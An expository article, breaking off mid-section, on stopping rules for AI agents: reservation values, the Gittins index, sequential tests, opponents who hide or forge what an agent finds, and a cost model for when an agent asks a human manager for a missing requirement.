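# When to stop searching: stopping rules for agents in adversarial search spaces

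## Costly search, its three exits and the opponents an agent may face

A stopping rule determines whether a searcher continues or stops after any history of steps and results. The theory of these rules grew out of the statistics of the 1940s, when Abraham Wald studied how many observations to take before accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Economists later applied it to job hunting, shopping and research. AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, face the same problem when they query a database or read through files, because every step uses resources and the next one may turn up nothing. The problem is harder when someone else has arranged what the agent will find or can mislead it about what remains, and most of the classical theory does not cover these cases.

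Take an agent that handles a purchase for a procurement manager. It has compared supplier prices when it notices that it lacks a specification: the longest lead time (the wait between order and delivery) that the manager will accept. An earlier order may contain the figure, or none may. The agent can go through the old orders, or it can ask. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, use this case as the running example for a mathematical model. Write $p$ for the probability that the records contain the specification, and $\alpha$ for the probability that one pass through them finds it if it is there. After $k$ failed passes, the chance that the next one succeeds is

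$$q(k) = \frac{p\,\alpha\,(1-\alpha)^k}{1-p+p\,(1-\alpha)^k}.$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, that chance is 30% on the first pass, 21% on the second, 14% on the third and 8% on the fourth. It falls because each failure makes it more likely that the figure was never in the records. The cost of a pass stays the same, and each one delays the purchase further.

### The parts of a search problem

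Economists usually describe a search as a row of closed boxes. Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) gave the standard version, in which a searcher called Pandora pays a fee to open a box and learn what it holds, may stop at any time, and keeps only the best reward she has found. Each option is a box, which for the purchasing agent could be a folder of old orders or a single order. The analogy is loose in one respect, because Pandora learns everything about a box by opening it once, while Wang and colleagues' agent can go through the same records several times and miss the figure each time.

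The inspection cost is what the agent gives up to open an option and learn its value. For a shopper, Weitzman counts not only fees but also the loss from doing without the item during the search. The outside option is what the agent gets if it stops without taking anything it has found. An employed job seeker keeps the current wage, while a shopper goes without the item, which may have negative value if the item is a part that a factory needs by Monday.

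Recall is the ability to return to an earlier find. The textbook *Optimal Stopping and Applications* illustrates it with a house seller who receives one offer a day and pays $c$ for each day of waiting. Without recall, a seller who stops on day $n$ gets $x_n - nc$, the latest offer less the cost of waiting. With recall, the seller gets $\max(x_1,\dots,x_n) - nc$, the best offer so far less the same cost. The purchasing agent has recall over old orders because they stay in the archive, but it can't return to a supplier's quote that expired at midnight.

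The same textbook formally defines a stopping rule. For each stage $n$, a function $\phi_n(x_1,\dots,x_n)$ gives the probability of stopping after the results $x_1$ to $x_n$. The function can depend only on results the agent has already seen. The rule is deterministic if every value is 0 or 1, and randomized otherwise. The definition also includes $\phi_0$, the probability of not starting.

A stopping rule doesn't determine which option to inspect next. Weitzman uses a separate selection rule to choose it, and both rules use reservation values. An option's reservation value is the sure payoff at which an agent is indifferent between taking that payoff and paying to inspect the option.

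### Three exits

An agent that has found something good enough takes it and stops. When it has found nothing good enough, it has three exits.

An agent can give up, ending the search and taking the outside option. The purchasing agent would then report that it could not complete the order. An agent can also escalate, handing the problem or a question to a human or a stronger system at a cost. Or it can switch, restarting its current approach or trying another. The purchasing agent might stop looking through the old orders and search the manager's correspondence with suppliers instead.

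Each exit requires the agent to estimate different things. To give up sensibly, it needs to know the value of the outside option and roughly what further search would bring. Escalating shifts part of the burden to someone else. Wang and colleagues charge one fee for interrupting the manager and another for the time the manager spends answering, and the purchase also has to wait until the manager is free. Escalating need not end the search, since in their model the agent can keep looking while its question is pending and withdraw the question if it finds the figure first.

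Switching commits the agent to using more resources, so whether it is worthwhile depends on the odds in the new place. *Optimal Stopping and Applications* gives a medical example, the "one-armed bandit". A doctor has $n$ patients, a new treatment with an unknown cure rate and a standard treatment with a known cure rate $p_0$. Stopping means moving all remaining patients to the standard treatment. If the doctor stops after $k$ patients, the expected total number of cures is the number so far plus $(n-k)p_0$, because the remaining $n-k$ patients still receive treatment.

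Few models contain all three exits. The model by Wang and colleagues does not allow giving up, because a task is complete only when the records or the manager have supplied the missing requirement. Weitzman's Pandora can give up or move on to another box, but she has nobody to ask. A rule that is optimal in one of these models may therefore be bad for an agent that has an exit the model lacks.

### Sunk costs

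Suppose the purchasing agent has made four passes at a cost of $c$ each and found nothing. If it asks the manager now, its total cost will be $4c$ plus the cost of asking. If it makes one more pass first, the total will be $4c$ plus $c$ plus the cost of whatever follows. Both totals include the sunk $4c$, so only future costs and gains should decide the next step. The formal models also leave out past costs. Wang and colleagues minimise the remaining cost, excluding fees the agent has already incurred. In Weitzman's model, the state of the search consists of the closed boxes and the best reward so far, and does not include what Pandora has already paid.

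Those four passes still matter because they taught the agent that the next pass has only about a 4% chance of success, down from 30%. That is a reason to stop regardless of the money already spent. A past payment can also change what a future success is worth. Before the agent notifies the manager, finding the figure would save both the notification fee and the answering fee. Once it has sent the question, the notification fee is spent, and finding the figure would save only the answering fee and the rest of the wait.

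If an agent keeps searching because it has already used so many resources, an opponent can easily exploit it just by making it use them early.

### What an opponent controls

The models above make generous assumptions about information. Pandora knows the fee and the odds for every box, and opening a box shows her its true contents. Wang and colleagues assume that the agent knows $p$ and $\alpha$, or has estimates of them, and that every successful search and every answer is correct. An opponent is anyone who can make one of these assumptions false, and it might control any of four things.

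- It may control where the prize is. Someone who does not want the agent to find the lead time can file the order under the wrong supplier, or delete it.
- It may control what inspection shows. A forged order can state a lead time of twelve weeks when the manager's limit is four. An opponent can also blur the evidence without forging it: in *Learning Against Nature* (2026), the decision maker guards against a worst case in which a signal has become almost uninformative.
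- It may control what a step costs. A records portal can load slowly, or bury each order in a hundred pages of boilerplate that the agent must pay to read.
- It may control what the agent hears about its progress. "Page 3 of 4" is a claim about remaining work, and a fifth page can follow the fourth.

An opponent can have some of these powers without the others. A stopping rule that works against an opponent who can only hide things may fail against one who can lie about them.

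### What an opponent knows

The terms for what an opponent knows come from the study of online algorithms, which must answer each request before they see the next. *On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms* (Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues, 1994) distinguishes opponents by when they make their choices. An oblivious opponent arranges the search space before the search starts and cannot react to the agent, like a supplier that slipped misleading papers into the archive last year. An adaptive opponent reacts to what the agent has done so far, as the same supplier would if it ran the portal the agent is querying and decided what to show after reading each query.

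Even an oblivious opponent may know the agent's rule. *Online algorithms* (Albers, 2003) explains that the standard assumption is that the adversary always knows the algorithm, but may or may not see the outcomes of its random choices. If the rule is deterministic, this makes no difference, because an opponent who knows the rule and controls everything the agent will meet can work out every move in advance. If the agent randomises, the opponent benefits from seeing those outcomes.

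The MIT lecture notes *Decision Theory* (2003) use scissors-stone-paper to show how randomness can protect a player. A player with a predictable sequence of moves loses every round to an opponent who has spotted it. A player who picks each move with probability one third breaks even on average, even if the opponent knows those probabilities, but would still lose every round to an opponent who could foresee the moves themselves. A searching agent can likewise randomise the order in which it opens folders or the step at which it quits. This gives some protection against an opponent who knows the rule, unless that opponent can also predict the random draws.

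Ben-David and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of adaptive opponent, because they compare the agent's cost with the opponent's. An adaptive online opponent must itself serve each request as soon as it makes it. An adaptive offline opponent may wait until the end and serve the whole sequence at the lowest total cost, which sets a harder standard for the agent.

### Real opponents and "Nature"

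Some opponents are real and have their own aims, which are rarely the exact opposite of the agent's. For example, a website owner who earns money from every page load does not care whether the agent finds the figure it is looking for.

Other opponents are imaginary. *Pandora's Box Reopened* (Auster and Che, 2025) studies a searcher who does not know how likely any box is to hold a reward. To find the worst case, it treats the problem as a zero-sum game, in which one player's loss is the other's gain, against a player called "Nature" who picks the rewards that are worst for the searcher. The device is old. *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) examined the axioms behind criteria for playing such games, and the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Statistical game* describes the version in which nature chooses a random process and a statistician chooses a decision rule.

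Nature's objective is whatever the analyst counts as bad for the agent, so changing that measure changes how Nature plays. A guarantee against Nature carries over to a real opponent if the opponent has no move that Nature lacked. In Auster and Che's model, the rewards are fixed before the search begins, and opening a box reveals its reward truthfully. The model's guarantee therefore covers a supplier who hid the order last year, but not one who forges the figure or moves the order after seeing which folder the agent opened first.

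### Four yardsticks

To call one stopping rule better than another, one needs a measure. Four are in use.

- Expected payoff is the average payoff, net of costs, under probabilities that the agent takes as known.
- The maxmin rule is the rule whose payoff in its worst case is highest, a demanding standard that in a plain search can amount to never opening a box, since every box might be empty.
- Regret is the gap between what the agent got and what it could have got had it known the true state. The minmax-regret rule is the rule whose largest possible regret is smallest.
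- The competitive ratio is the worst-case ratio between a rule's cost (or payoff) and that of the best choice in hindsight.

Suppose the old orders fill ten folders, each folder costs $1 to read, and the agent finds the lead time in the fourth folder it reads. The agent pays $4 but would have paid $1 had it known where to look, so its regret is $3 and the ratio of the two costs is 4. If each folder cost $100, the regret would be $300 and the ratio would still be 4. The competitive ratio of the agent's rule is the largest such ratio over all the places where the lead time could be. The usual definition, which Albers gives, also allows a fixed extra cost on top of the ratio.

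The hindsight benchmark in this example still subtracts the cost of opening the right folder. Auster and Che do the same. Their all-knowing "oracle" gets the reward minus the lowest inspection cost among the boxes that contain one, or zero if every box is empty. Leaving out this cost would make every rule look worse against the benchmark.

The choice between subtracting and dividing also determines whether sunk costs can affect the decision to stop. With subtraction, money already spent adds the same amount to the agent's regret in every state, so it doesn't change the comparison between continuing and stopping. With division, it can change the comparison because the same sum raises the ratio more in states where the best choice in hindsight was cheap.

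### Step budgets

The simplest safeguard is a step budget, which depends on none of this. It is a fixed limit on steps, tokens (the units of text that language model providers bill by) or money, set before the search starts. For AI agents the limit usually sits in the harness, the program around the model that runs its steps, supplies its tools and can force it to stop. As a stopping rule, a budget of $B$ steps has $\phi_n = 0$ for every $n$ below $B$ and $\phi_B = 1$, whatever the results. It resembles what Beyhaghi and Cai (2023), in *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem*, call a fully non-adaptive policy, which lists boxes in advance and inspects all of them. In practice the agent may stop before it reaches the budget.

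Evidence-driven stopping means stopping because of what the results show, rather than because of the step count or the deadline. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) describes a run in which Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 failed to do this. The model was trying to answer a question with a search tool that had stopped working. It called every result irrelevant but kept searching until its budget ran out. A long run of useless results is a much better reason to stop than a single one, since after one failure a reworded query might work or the tool might recover.

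A money budget limits what an agent spends even when every signal it receives is false, while a step budget does so only if no opponent can raise the price of a step. Neither budget determines which exit the agent takes when it reaches the limit. It gives up unless someone has programmed the harness to pass the question to the manager or try another source.

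## Stopping when the odds are known

A step budget ignores what the agent finds. An agent that knows the odds and the inspection costs before it starts can do better, and for several kinds of search there are exact rules for when to stop. These rules all assume that nobody is working against the agent.

### Reservation values

In Weitzman's problem, Pandora pays $c_i$ to open box $i$, which holds a reward $v_i$ whose probability distribution she knows. The rewards are independent, so she learns nothing about the other boxes by opening one.

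In principle, she could find the best plan by working backwards from the last closed box. But the plan would have to cover every set of boxes that might still be closed, and twenty boxes have more than a million such sets. Weitzman's solution needs only one number per box, its reservation value, which she can compute without considering the other boxes.

Imagine a single closed box next to a sure payoff $z$. If Pandora takes the sure payoff, she gets $z$. If she opens the box and keeps the better of the two, she gets $E[\max(v,z)] - c$ on average. She is indifferent when these are equal, and subtracting $z$ from both sides gives

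$$c = E[\max(v - z,\, 0)].$$

The right-hand side is the average amount by which the box's value exceeds $z$, counting any shortfall as zero. It shrinks steadily as $z$ rises, so exactly one $z$ solves the equation.

Many boxes either pay $u$, with probability $p$, or pay nothing. The box then beats $z$ by $u - z$ with probability $p$, so $c = p(u - z)$ and

$$z = u - \frac{c}{p},$$

as long as the result is not negative. There is another way to read this formula. If Pandora had an endless supply of identical boxes, she would open $1/p$ of them on average before one paid. Her fees would come to $c/p$, and she would be left with $z$.

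Her best strategy is to stop as soon as the best payoff available to her, including the outside option, is at least as high as the reservation value of every closed box. Until then, she should keep opening the closed box with the highest reservation value.

Pandora has two boxes and an outside option of zero. Box A costs 15 to open and pays 100 with probability 0.5. Box B costs 20 and pays 240 with probability 0.2. Pandora should open B first because its reservation value is $240 - 20/0.2 = 140$, while A's is $100 - 15/0.5 = 70$. This is true even though A is cheaper, pays more often, and is worth more on average on its own (35 versus 28).

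In either order, she wins 240 with probability 0.2, 100 with probability 0.4, and otherwise nothing, for an average of 88. Only the fees differ. If she starts with A and finds 100, B is still worth opening because 100 is less than 140. She therefore always pays both fees and nets 53 on average. If she starts with B, she can skip A whenever B contains the 240, which lowers her average fees from 35 to 32 and raises her average net to 56.

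In Weitzman's original example, box A pays 55 where this one pays nothing. That change leaves A's reservation value at 70, because only rewards above $z$ enter the equation, but it raises the value of the whole search to 78 by Beyhaghi and Cai's calculation without discounting. The lower rewards don't affect the order because Pandora can open a box at any time, and the only reason to open it now is the chance that it ends the search. For the same reason, she tends to open boxes with a small chance of a large prize early.

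The outside option determines when she gives up. If it were worth 80, she would open B, and if B were empty, she would take the 80 and leave A closed. If it were worth 150, she would open neither box.

A simpler method, one-step look-ahead, opens whichever box would add the most if the search had to end right after it. It stops at the right moment, since one more box adds something on average exactly when its reservation value exceeds the best payoff in hand. But it can open boxes in the wrong order, and here it would start with A. In *The Gittins Index*, Scully and Terenin (2025) give a similar example in which this mistake loses only 0.1 out of 11.4, but they point to other cases where the loss can be arbitrarily large.

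A step budget can reverse the order. If Pandora may open only one box, she should open A, because it is worth 35 alone and B is worth 28. Weitzman notes that his rule no longer gives the best order when she may open only some of the boxes. An agent with a tight budget may therefore need to search in a different order as well as stop sooner.

### Why the rule is optimal

Weitzman proved the result by induction. He assumed the rule was right for any $m$ closed boxes, added one more, and showed that opening the box with the highest reservation value first beats starting with any other. The algebra is long, but Kleinberg, Waggoner and Weyl (2016) found a shorter argument based on financial options. Their paper, *Descending Price Optimally Coordinates Search*, is about auctions in which bidders must pay to learn what an item is worth to them.

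Suppose an investor offers to pay the fee $c$ for every box Pandora opens. In return, if she takes a reward above the box's reservation value $z$, the investor gets the excess. By the definition of $z$, the excess in a box averages $c$. On average, the investor breaks even if Pandora takes every opened box whose reward is above $z$, and loses money if she sometimes leaves one.

With the investor paying, searching is free, but each box is worth at most $z$ to her. Its capped value is $\min(v,z)$. Let $O$ be 1 if she opens the box and 0 otherwise, and let $T$ be 1 if she takes its reward. Then

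$$E[T v - O c] = E[T v - O\max(v-z,0)] \le E[T\min(v,z)].$$

The first step replaces the fee with the average excess, which is valid because she decides whether to open the box before she sees $v$. The second step holds because she can't take a reward without opening its box. Summing over the boxes shows that, on average, no strategy can net more than the highest capped value among them.

Weitzman's rule reaches this limit. When Pandora finds more in a box than its reservation value, she stops and takes the contents, because every closed box has an equal or lower reservation value. She therefore never gives up an excess. She also always ends up with the highest capped value, because a closed box's capped value is at most its $z$, and she already holds at least that much.

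In the example, A's capped value is 70 half the time and B's is 140 a fifth of the time. The limit is $0.2 \times 140 + 0.8 \times 0.5 \times 70 = 56$, which is what she gets on average by starting with B. If she starts with A, there is a 10% chance that A holds 100 and B holds 240, in which case she takes B and gives up A's excess of 30 over its capped value. This lowers her average payoff by 3, to 53.

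### When to switch

If each box stands for a different approach to a task, Weitzman's rule also covers when to switch approaches. After trying one, the agent compares the payoff it found with the highest reservation value among the untried approaches, and it switches if that reservation value is higher.

Most approaches take more than one step to evaluate, however. The Gittins index extends the reservation value to options that change as the agent works on them. An option's index is the sure payoff that would leave the agent indifferent between taking it now and working on the option for at least one more step, with the payoff still available later. Scully and Terenin prove that a policy is optimal if and only if the agent always works on the option with the highest current index. The agent switches when its current option's index falls below another's, and it may come back later. The theorem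 requires that the options be independent, that an option stay unchanged while the agent works on something else, and that either every option eventually finish or later rewards count for less.

Weitzman's rule requires options to stay unchanged, so it can fail when they expire. *A $1/2$-Approximation for Pandora's Problem with Deadlines* (2026) gives an example with two boxes. The second has a slightly higher reservation value because of a rare, large prize and a lower opening cost, so the rule sends the agent there first, and the first box's deadline passes in the meantime. In such cases the rule can do arbitrarily badly compared with the best strategy. A supplier could create this situation by letting a quote lapse while the agent is reading something else.

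### Repeated attempts at a target that may not exist

When the purchasing agent fails to find the lead time in the old orders, the lead time may be missing or the agent may have overlooked it. As before, $p$ is the probability that the records contain the lead time, and $\alpha$ is the probability that a single pass finds it if it is there.

If the records contain the figure, $k$ passes in a row all miss it with probability $(1-\alpha)^k$. If they don't, $k$ failures are certain. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the figure is there after $k$ failures is

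$$p_k = \frac{p(1-\alpha)^k}{1-p+p(1-\alpha)^k}.$$

The next pass succeeds if the figure is there and the pass finds it, so its chance of success is $q(k) = \alpha\,p_k$, as given earlier.

The arithmetic is easier in odds. Each failed pass multiplies the odds that the figure is there by $1-\alpha$. With $p = 0.6$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the odds start at 3 to 2 and halve each time.

Suppose finding the figure is worth $u = 100$, each pass costs $c = 5$, and the outside option is worth nothing. After $k$ failures, the Gittins index of the records is $u - c/q(k)$, which is the formula for a two-outcome box with $q(k)$ in place of $p$.

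| Failed passes so far | Chance the figure is there | Chance the next pass succeeds | Index of the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0.30 | 83 |
| 1 | 43% | 0.21 | 77 |
| 2 | 27% | 0.14 | 63 |
| 3 | 16% | 0.08 | 37 |
| 4 | 9% | 0.04 | below 0 |
| 5 | 4% | 0.02 | below 0 |

Another pass is worth its cost while $q(k)\,u > c$, which here means a chance of success above 5%. The agent should give up after four failures, when the chance has fallen to 4.3%. It has no reason to look further ahead, because $q(k)$ only falls and a later pass would be an even worse bet. In general, as long as $\alpha u > c$, the agent gives up at the smallest $k$ for which

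$$(1-\alpha)^k \le \frac{c\,(1-p)}{p\,(\alpha u - c)}.$$

With these numbers, the agent finds the figure 56% of the time, makes 2.7 passes on average and nets about 43. Stopping after two failures would net 36.5.

The optimal rule is a step budget of four passes. Until the agent succeeds, it sees only failures, so the count of failures contains all its evidence. Wang and colleagues prove that the count is also sufficient in their larger model, and that each task has a finite limit on worthwhile searches. The limit depends on the odds. With $p = 0.3$ the agent in this example should give up after two failures, and with $p = 0.9$ after seven. If $p = 1$, the agent learns nothing from failures about whether the figure exists, so $q(k)$ stays at 0.5 and it never gives up, which is why Wang and colleagues exclude that case. If the agent can ask the manager and would rather do so than give up without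 asking, stopping becomes more valuable and the limit falls.

The agent can also use the index to decide when to switch sources. Suppose the manager's correspondence is a second source with the same cost and odds as box A, and that whether it contains the figure is independent of whether the records do. Its reservation value is 70. The agent should start with the records, where the index is 83 before the first pass and 77 before the second. If both passes fail, the index falls to 63, so the agent should try the correspondence. If the figure isn't there, the agent should return to the records for up to two more passes before giving up.

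### Several places to look

When a target could be in several places, failing to find it in one makes the others more likely. *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop* (Ross, 1968; journal version 1969) studies an object hidden in one of $m$ boxes, with probability $p_i$ of being in box $i$. Searching box $i$ costs $c_i$ and, if the object is there, finds it with probability $\alpha_i$. The searcher earns a reward $R_i$ for finding the object in box $i$ and may give up at any time.

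The boxes can be ranked by $\alpha_i p_i / c_i$, the chance of success per unit of cost, with the probabilities updated after each failure. The statistician David Blackwell had already shown that always searching the top-ranked box minimises the expected cost for a searcher who never gives up. Ross showed that when all the rewards are equal, a searcher who can give up should always either search the top-ranked box or stop.

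With unequal rewards, the searcher should either search the top-ranked box immediately or never search it. Searching a box that offers no reward can also be worthwhile. In one of Ross's examples, the object is in box 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise in box 2. A search of box 1 costs 5 and is certain to find the object if it is there, but finding it earns nothing. A search of box 2 costs 10, and finding the object there earns 210. Searching box 1 first nets 45 on average, compared with 42.5 for searching box 2 first, because the searcher learns whether box 2 is worth searching.

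Deciding when to stop is harder than choosing where to look. Ross proved that if the expected reward from one search of some box exceeds its cost, so that $\alpha_i p_i R_i > c_i$, continuing is at least as good as stopping. But continuing can be worthwhile even when no box meets this condition. Suppose every search costs 50 and finding the object earns 100. The object is in box 1 with probability 0.4 and in box 2 with probability 0.6. If the object is in the box searched, a search always finds it in box 1 and finds it 65% of the time in box 2. On average, the best plan with exactly one search loses 10, and the best plan with two loses 1, so a searcher who looks only one or two steps ahead will never start. However, searching box 1 once and then box 2 up to twice nets 2.15 on average, and continuing until the object turns up nets about 3.8.

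Unlike in the archive, a failure here can improve the prospects. If box 1 is empty, the object must be in box 2, and from then on every search is worth 65 and costs 50. One-step look-ahead therefore stops too soon here. It finds the right stopping point in the archive because each failure there makes the next pass less promising.

Ross's model can allow for a missing target by including a box in which a search never succeeds. Each failed search elsewhere then makes it more likely that the target is in that box, which eventually gives the searcher a reason to give up. *Optimal Stopping in a Discrete Search Problem* notes that for this version, the best order of search was known but the best stopping rule was not. It shows that looking $m$ searches ahead gives the right stopping point if the penalty for giving up satisfies a certain condition. Ross also bounded the loss from a step budget.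 If $D$ is the largest reward net of the cost of one search and $c$ is the lowest search cost, a searcher who makes the best use of at most $n$ searches loses at most $D^2/(nc)$ compared with one who has no limit.

### Stopping on accumulated evidence

In the archive, each result before a success can only count against finding one. More often, some results favor a hypothesis and others count against it, and the agent has to decide when it has enough evidence to stop. Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) covers the general case of choosing between two hypotheses, $H_1$ and $H_0$, as observations arrive one at a time.

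After each observation, the tester computes the likelihood ratio

$$\Lambda_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_i \mid H_1)}{P(x_i \mid H_0)},$$

which measures how much more probable the results so far are under $H_1$ than under $H_0$. Testing continues while the ratio lies between two boundaries. At the upper boundary the tester accepts $H_1$, and at the lower boundary $H_0$. For an error rate of $\varepsilon$ in either direction, the boundaries are $(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$ and its inverse, or 19 and 1/19 for 5% errors. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Sequential probability ratio test* notes that such formulas are exact only if the ratio lands precisely on a boundary when the test stops. In practice it usually jumps a little past.

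An agent may have to decide whether its search tool works. If a working tool returns a relevant result for 60% of queries and a broken one does so by chance for 10%, each relevant result multiplies the odds that the tool works by 6, and each irrelevant one multiplies them by 4/9. If the odds start at 1, two relevant results in a row raise them to 36, enough to conclude that the tool works, and four irrelevant ones in a row lower them to about 1/26, enough to conclude that it is broken. If the results are mixed, the agent keeps testing, and one relevant result offsets roughly two irrelevant ones.

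The archive search is a special case of this test. The agent's odds that the figure is there equal its starting odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. With the values above, another pass is worthwhile only while the chance that the figure is there exceeds $c/(\alpha u) = 10\%$, or odds of 1 to 9. Starting from odds of 3 to 2, the agent stops once the ratio falls to 0.074. Each failed pass halves the ratio, so the agent stops after four, when the ratio is 1/16, or 0.0625. If a pass finds the figure, the test ends at once with the conclusion that the figure is there.

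In 1948 Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with error rates at least as low as those of Wald's sequential test needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. In *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026) calculated how many fewer observations Wald's test needs than a test with a sample size fixed in advance. They modelled the evidence as a continuous random path that drifts up under one hypothesis and down under the other. When both error rates have the same limit, Wald's test reduces the average number of observations by between 36% and 75%. The reduction is 41% at an accuracy of 80%, 51% at 95% and 58% at 99%.

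A fixed sample size is a step budget that the tester always uses up, so these figures measure how much evidence-driven stopping saves when the odds are known. The saving is an average, and a single run can last longer than the fixed sample. The saving can also almost disappear under whichever hypothesis takes longer to settle, when the two error limits are very small and unequal.

### The assumptions an opponent can break

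#### Known odds

The order in Weitzman's rule depends on $c/p$, which changes quickly when $p$ is small. Box B's reservation value is 140 if its chance of holding the prize is 20%, but only 40 if the chance is 10%. Below about 8%, the box isn't worth opening. The rule sends the agent to long shots like this one early, so an opponent who can inflate a small probability can determine where the search begins. In the archive, if an opponent convinces the agent that the figure is certainly there, the agent has no reason to give up.

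Not knowing the odds is less of a problem if the agent can learn them as it searches. Adam (1999), in *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative*, shows that rules based on reservation values remain optimal for a large class of learning methods. But an opponent may have chosen the results the agent learns from.

#### Independent options

When rewards are correlated, opening one box changes the odds for the others. Weitzman thought that the best strategy could then become very complicated, and Auster and Che note that a single fixed index per box generally no longer works. According to Beyhaghi and Cai, Chawla and colleagues showed that when a searcher knows the correlations only from samples, no computationally efficient strategy can guarantee even a fixed fraction of what the best plan with a preset order would earn. An opponent who copies one misleading document into many folders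 creates this kind of correlation, and a searcher guarding against the worst form of it needs a different rule.

Repeated attempts also have to be independent. Suppose someone has filed the order under the wrong supplier, and the agent looks under the right one on every pass. Four failures then have the same cause and count as only one. The agent believes the chance that the figure is there has dropped to 9%, when the evidence supports only a drop to 43%.

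#### Known costs

Weitzman's rule still works when costs are random, as long as they are independent of everything else, because Pandora can use the average cost. The rule fails if an opponent can raise a fee after she has chosen a box. If box B turned out to cost 60 to open, it would not have been worth opening, and she would learn this only after paying.

An agent can also get stuck when a search is free. Ross assumes that every search costs something, and gives an example of what happens otherwise. The object is in box 1 with probability 0.1, and each search there is free and finds it half the time if it is there. It is in box 2 with probability 0.9, where one search costs 1 and always finds it. The reward is 10 in either box. Adding one more free search before searching box 2 always improves the plan slightly, so an agent that takes the best-looking step each time never searches box 2.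 It earns 1 on average, while searching box 1 a few times and then box 2 would earn about 9.

#### Truthful inspection

In the standard problem, Pandora learns exactly what a box holds when she inspects it. *Feasible Search Behavior* (Sato and Shirakawa, 2026) studies what changes when inspection reveals only part of this, as when an online platform decides which details and reviews appear on a product page. She knows how informative each page is, so nobody deceives her. For a box with two possible rewards, the reservation value can still fall anywhere from the average reward minus the fee, if inspection reveals nothing, to the usual value, if it reveals everything. For box B, the range is 28 to 140. If inspecting B revealed nothing and inspecting A revealed everything, she would inspect A first.

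Sato and Shirakawa also show that a platform paid per page visit can steer consumers to the pages of its choice while leaving them no better off than if the pages gave no information. An opponent who can forge a result has even more control over when the search ends. For example, a false report that box B holds 240 ends the search immediately, before box A is opened.

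## Escalating to a human as a priced choice

When the purchasing agent runs out of promising records, it can still ask the manager for the lead time. Wang and colleagues' model includes a price for the interruption, the manager's time and the wait, so the agent can compare escalating with continuing to search.

### What a question costs

Time runs in periods, each long enough for one search or one unit of other work. The agent pays $w$ for every period in which the task is unfinished and $c$ for every search. Sending a question costs $\kappa$, the price of the interruption, and receiving an answer costs $\eta$, the price of the human's time. In each period the human is available with probability $a$, whatever happened before, and the agent must decide whether to send its question before it knows. It minimises the expected total

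$$E\left[\,wC + cN_S + \kappa N_Q + \eta N_H\,\right],$$

where $C$ is the number of periods until the task is complete, and $N_S$, $N_Q$ and $N_H$ count the searches, the questions sent and the answers received.

An answer takes $1/a$ periods on average to arrive, so an agent that asks and then only waits has an expected cost of $\kappa + \eta + w/a$. The model doesn't allow the agent to give up. If it did, the agent should give up once further searches were no longer worth their cost and failing the task would cost less than asking and waiting.

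### Two thresholds on failed searches

Suppose the agent has done everything else and only the lead time is missing. Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy then depends only on the number of failed searches, with one threshold before the agent asks and another after.

Once the question is pending and the human is away, the agent should search again if and only if

$$q(k)\left(\eta + \frac{w}{a}\right) > c,$$

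where $q(k)$ is the chance, derived in the previous section, that the next search succeeds after $k$ failures. The term in brackets is what a success would save. It leaves out the interruption fee, which is already sunk.

In their example, $w = \eta = 1$, $a = 0.5$ and $c = 0.1$, with the archive's odds of $p = 0.6$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. The term in brackets is 3, so another search is worthwhile as long as its chance of success is above 3.3%. That chance is 4.3% after four failures and 2.2% after five, so the agent stops after five. If the manager were available in only one period out of ten, the term in brackets would be 11 and the agent would stop after seven failures.

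Before the agent asks, a successful search also saves the interruption fee $\kappa$, so the threshold rises with $\kappa$. An agent that has not searched yet expects to pay $\kappa + 2.48$ if it asks at once and keeps searching whenever the manager is away. If it searches once and asks only after a failure, it expects to pay $0.7\kappa + 2.96$, because there is a 30% chance that it never has to ask. The two amounts are equal when $\kappa$ is about 1.6.

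| Interruption fee $\kappa$ | Failed searches before asking |
|---|---|
| 1.5 or less | 0 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 |
| 60 | 6 |

With an interruption fee of 60, the agent makes a sixth search that it would skip if its question were already pending. This search has a 2.2% chance of success, so it saves an average of 1.34 in interruption fees, while delaying the question adds about 1.03 in other costs. A seventh search would save only 0.69 in fees and add 1.07 in other costs, so the agent asks its question after the sixth.

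If the agent doesn't know the odds that another search will succeed, choosing between searching again and asking a human resembles the ski-rental problem, in which a skier decides when to stop renting skis and buy them without knowing how long the season will last.

### Other work and questions that can be withdrawn

Most agents notice a gap while they still have other things to do. The purchasing agent, for example, may still have to work out what each supplier's offer costs with shipping. Wang and colleagues show that such work can be a reason for the agent to ask its question sooner, even though it could usefully do the work first.

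Their illustration simplifies the search so that a single pass settles whether the figure is in the records, which it is with probability 0.5. The costs are $w = \kappa = \eta = 1$ and $c = 0.1$, and the manager is available half the time. The expected total costs are:

| | Search first, ask after a failure | Ask first, search while waiting | Ask first, then no searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 | 4.00 |
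| One unit of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 | 4.00 |

One unit of work adds 0.50 to the cost of searching first, because half the time the search succeeds and the agent then needs another period to do the work. It adds only 0.25 to the cost of asking first, because an answer in the first period arrives while the agent is working. The work therefore makes asking first the better choice, and the chance that the manager has to answer rises from 50% to 75%.

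In the last column, asking is a handoff, so the agent can't search for the figure once it has sent the question. An agent with one unit of work then searches first, at a total cost of 3.60. If it can keep searching after it asks, and withdraw the question when a search succeeds, it asks first and the total cost falls to 3.55. The manager answers more often, and the additional fees for questions and answers come to 0.75, but finishing sooner saves 0.75 and fewer searches save another 0.05.

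The effects are common beyond this illustration. Wang and colleagues solved the single-agent problem for a grid of settings with repeated searches. Adding a unit of work raised the expected number of answers in at least 88% of the settings. The option to withdraw lowered the cost in all of them and also raised the number of answers in 19% to 40%. Asking few questions is therefore poor evidence that an agent escalates well.

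### Several agents with one human

A manager may oversee many purchasing agents but can answer only one question per available period, so the other agents have to wait. Wang and colleagues prove that no rule that scores each question by its own urgency and odds, then answers the highest score first, is always optimal.

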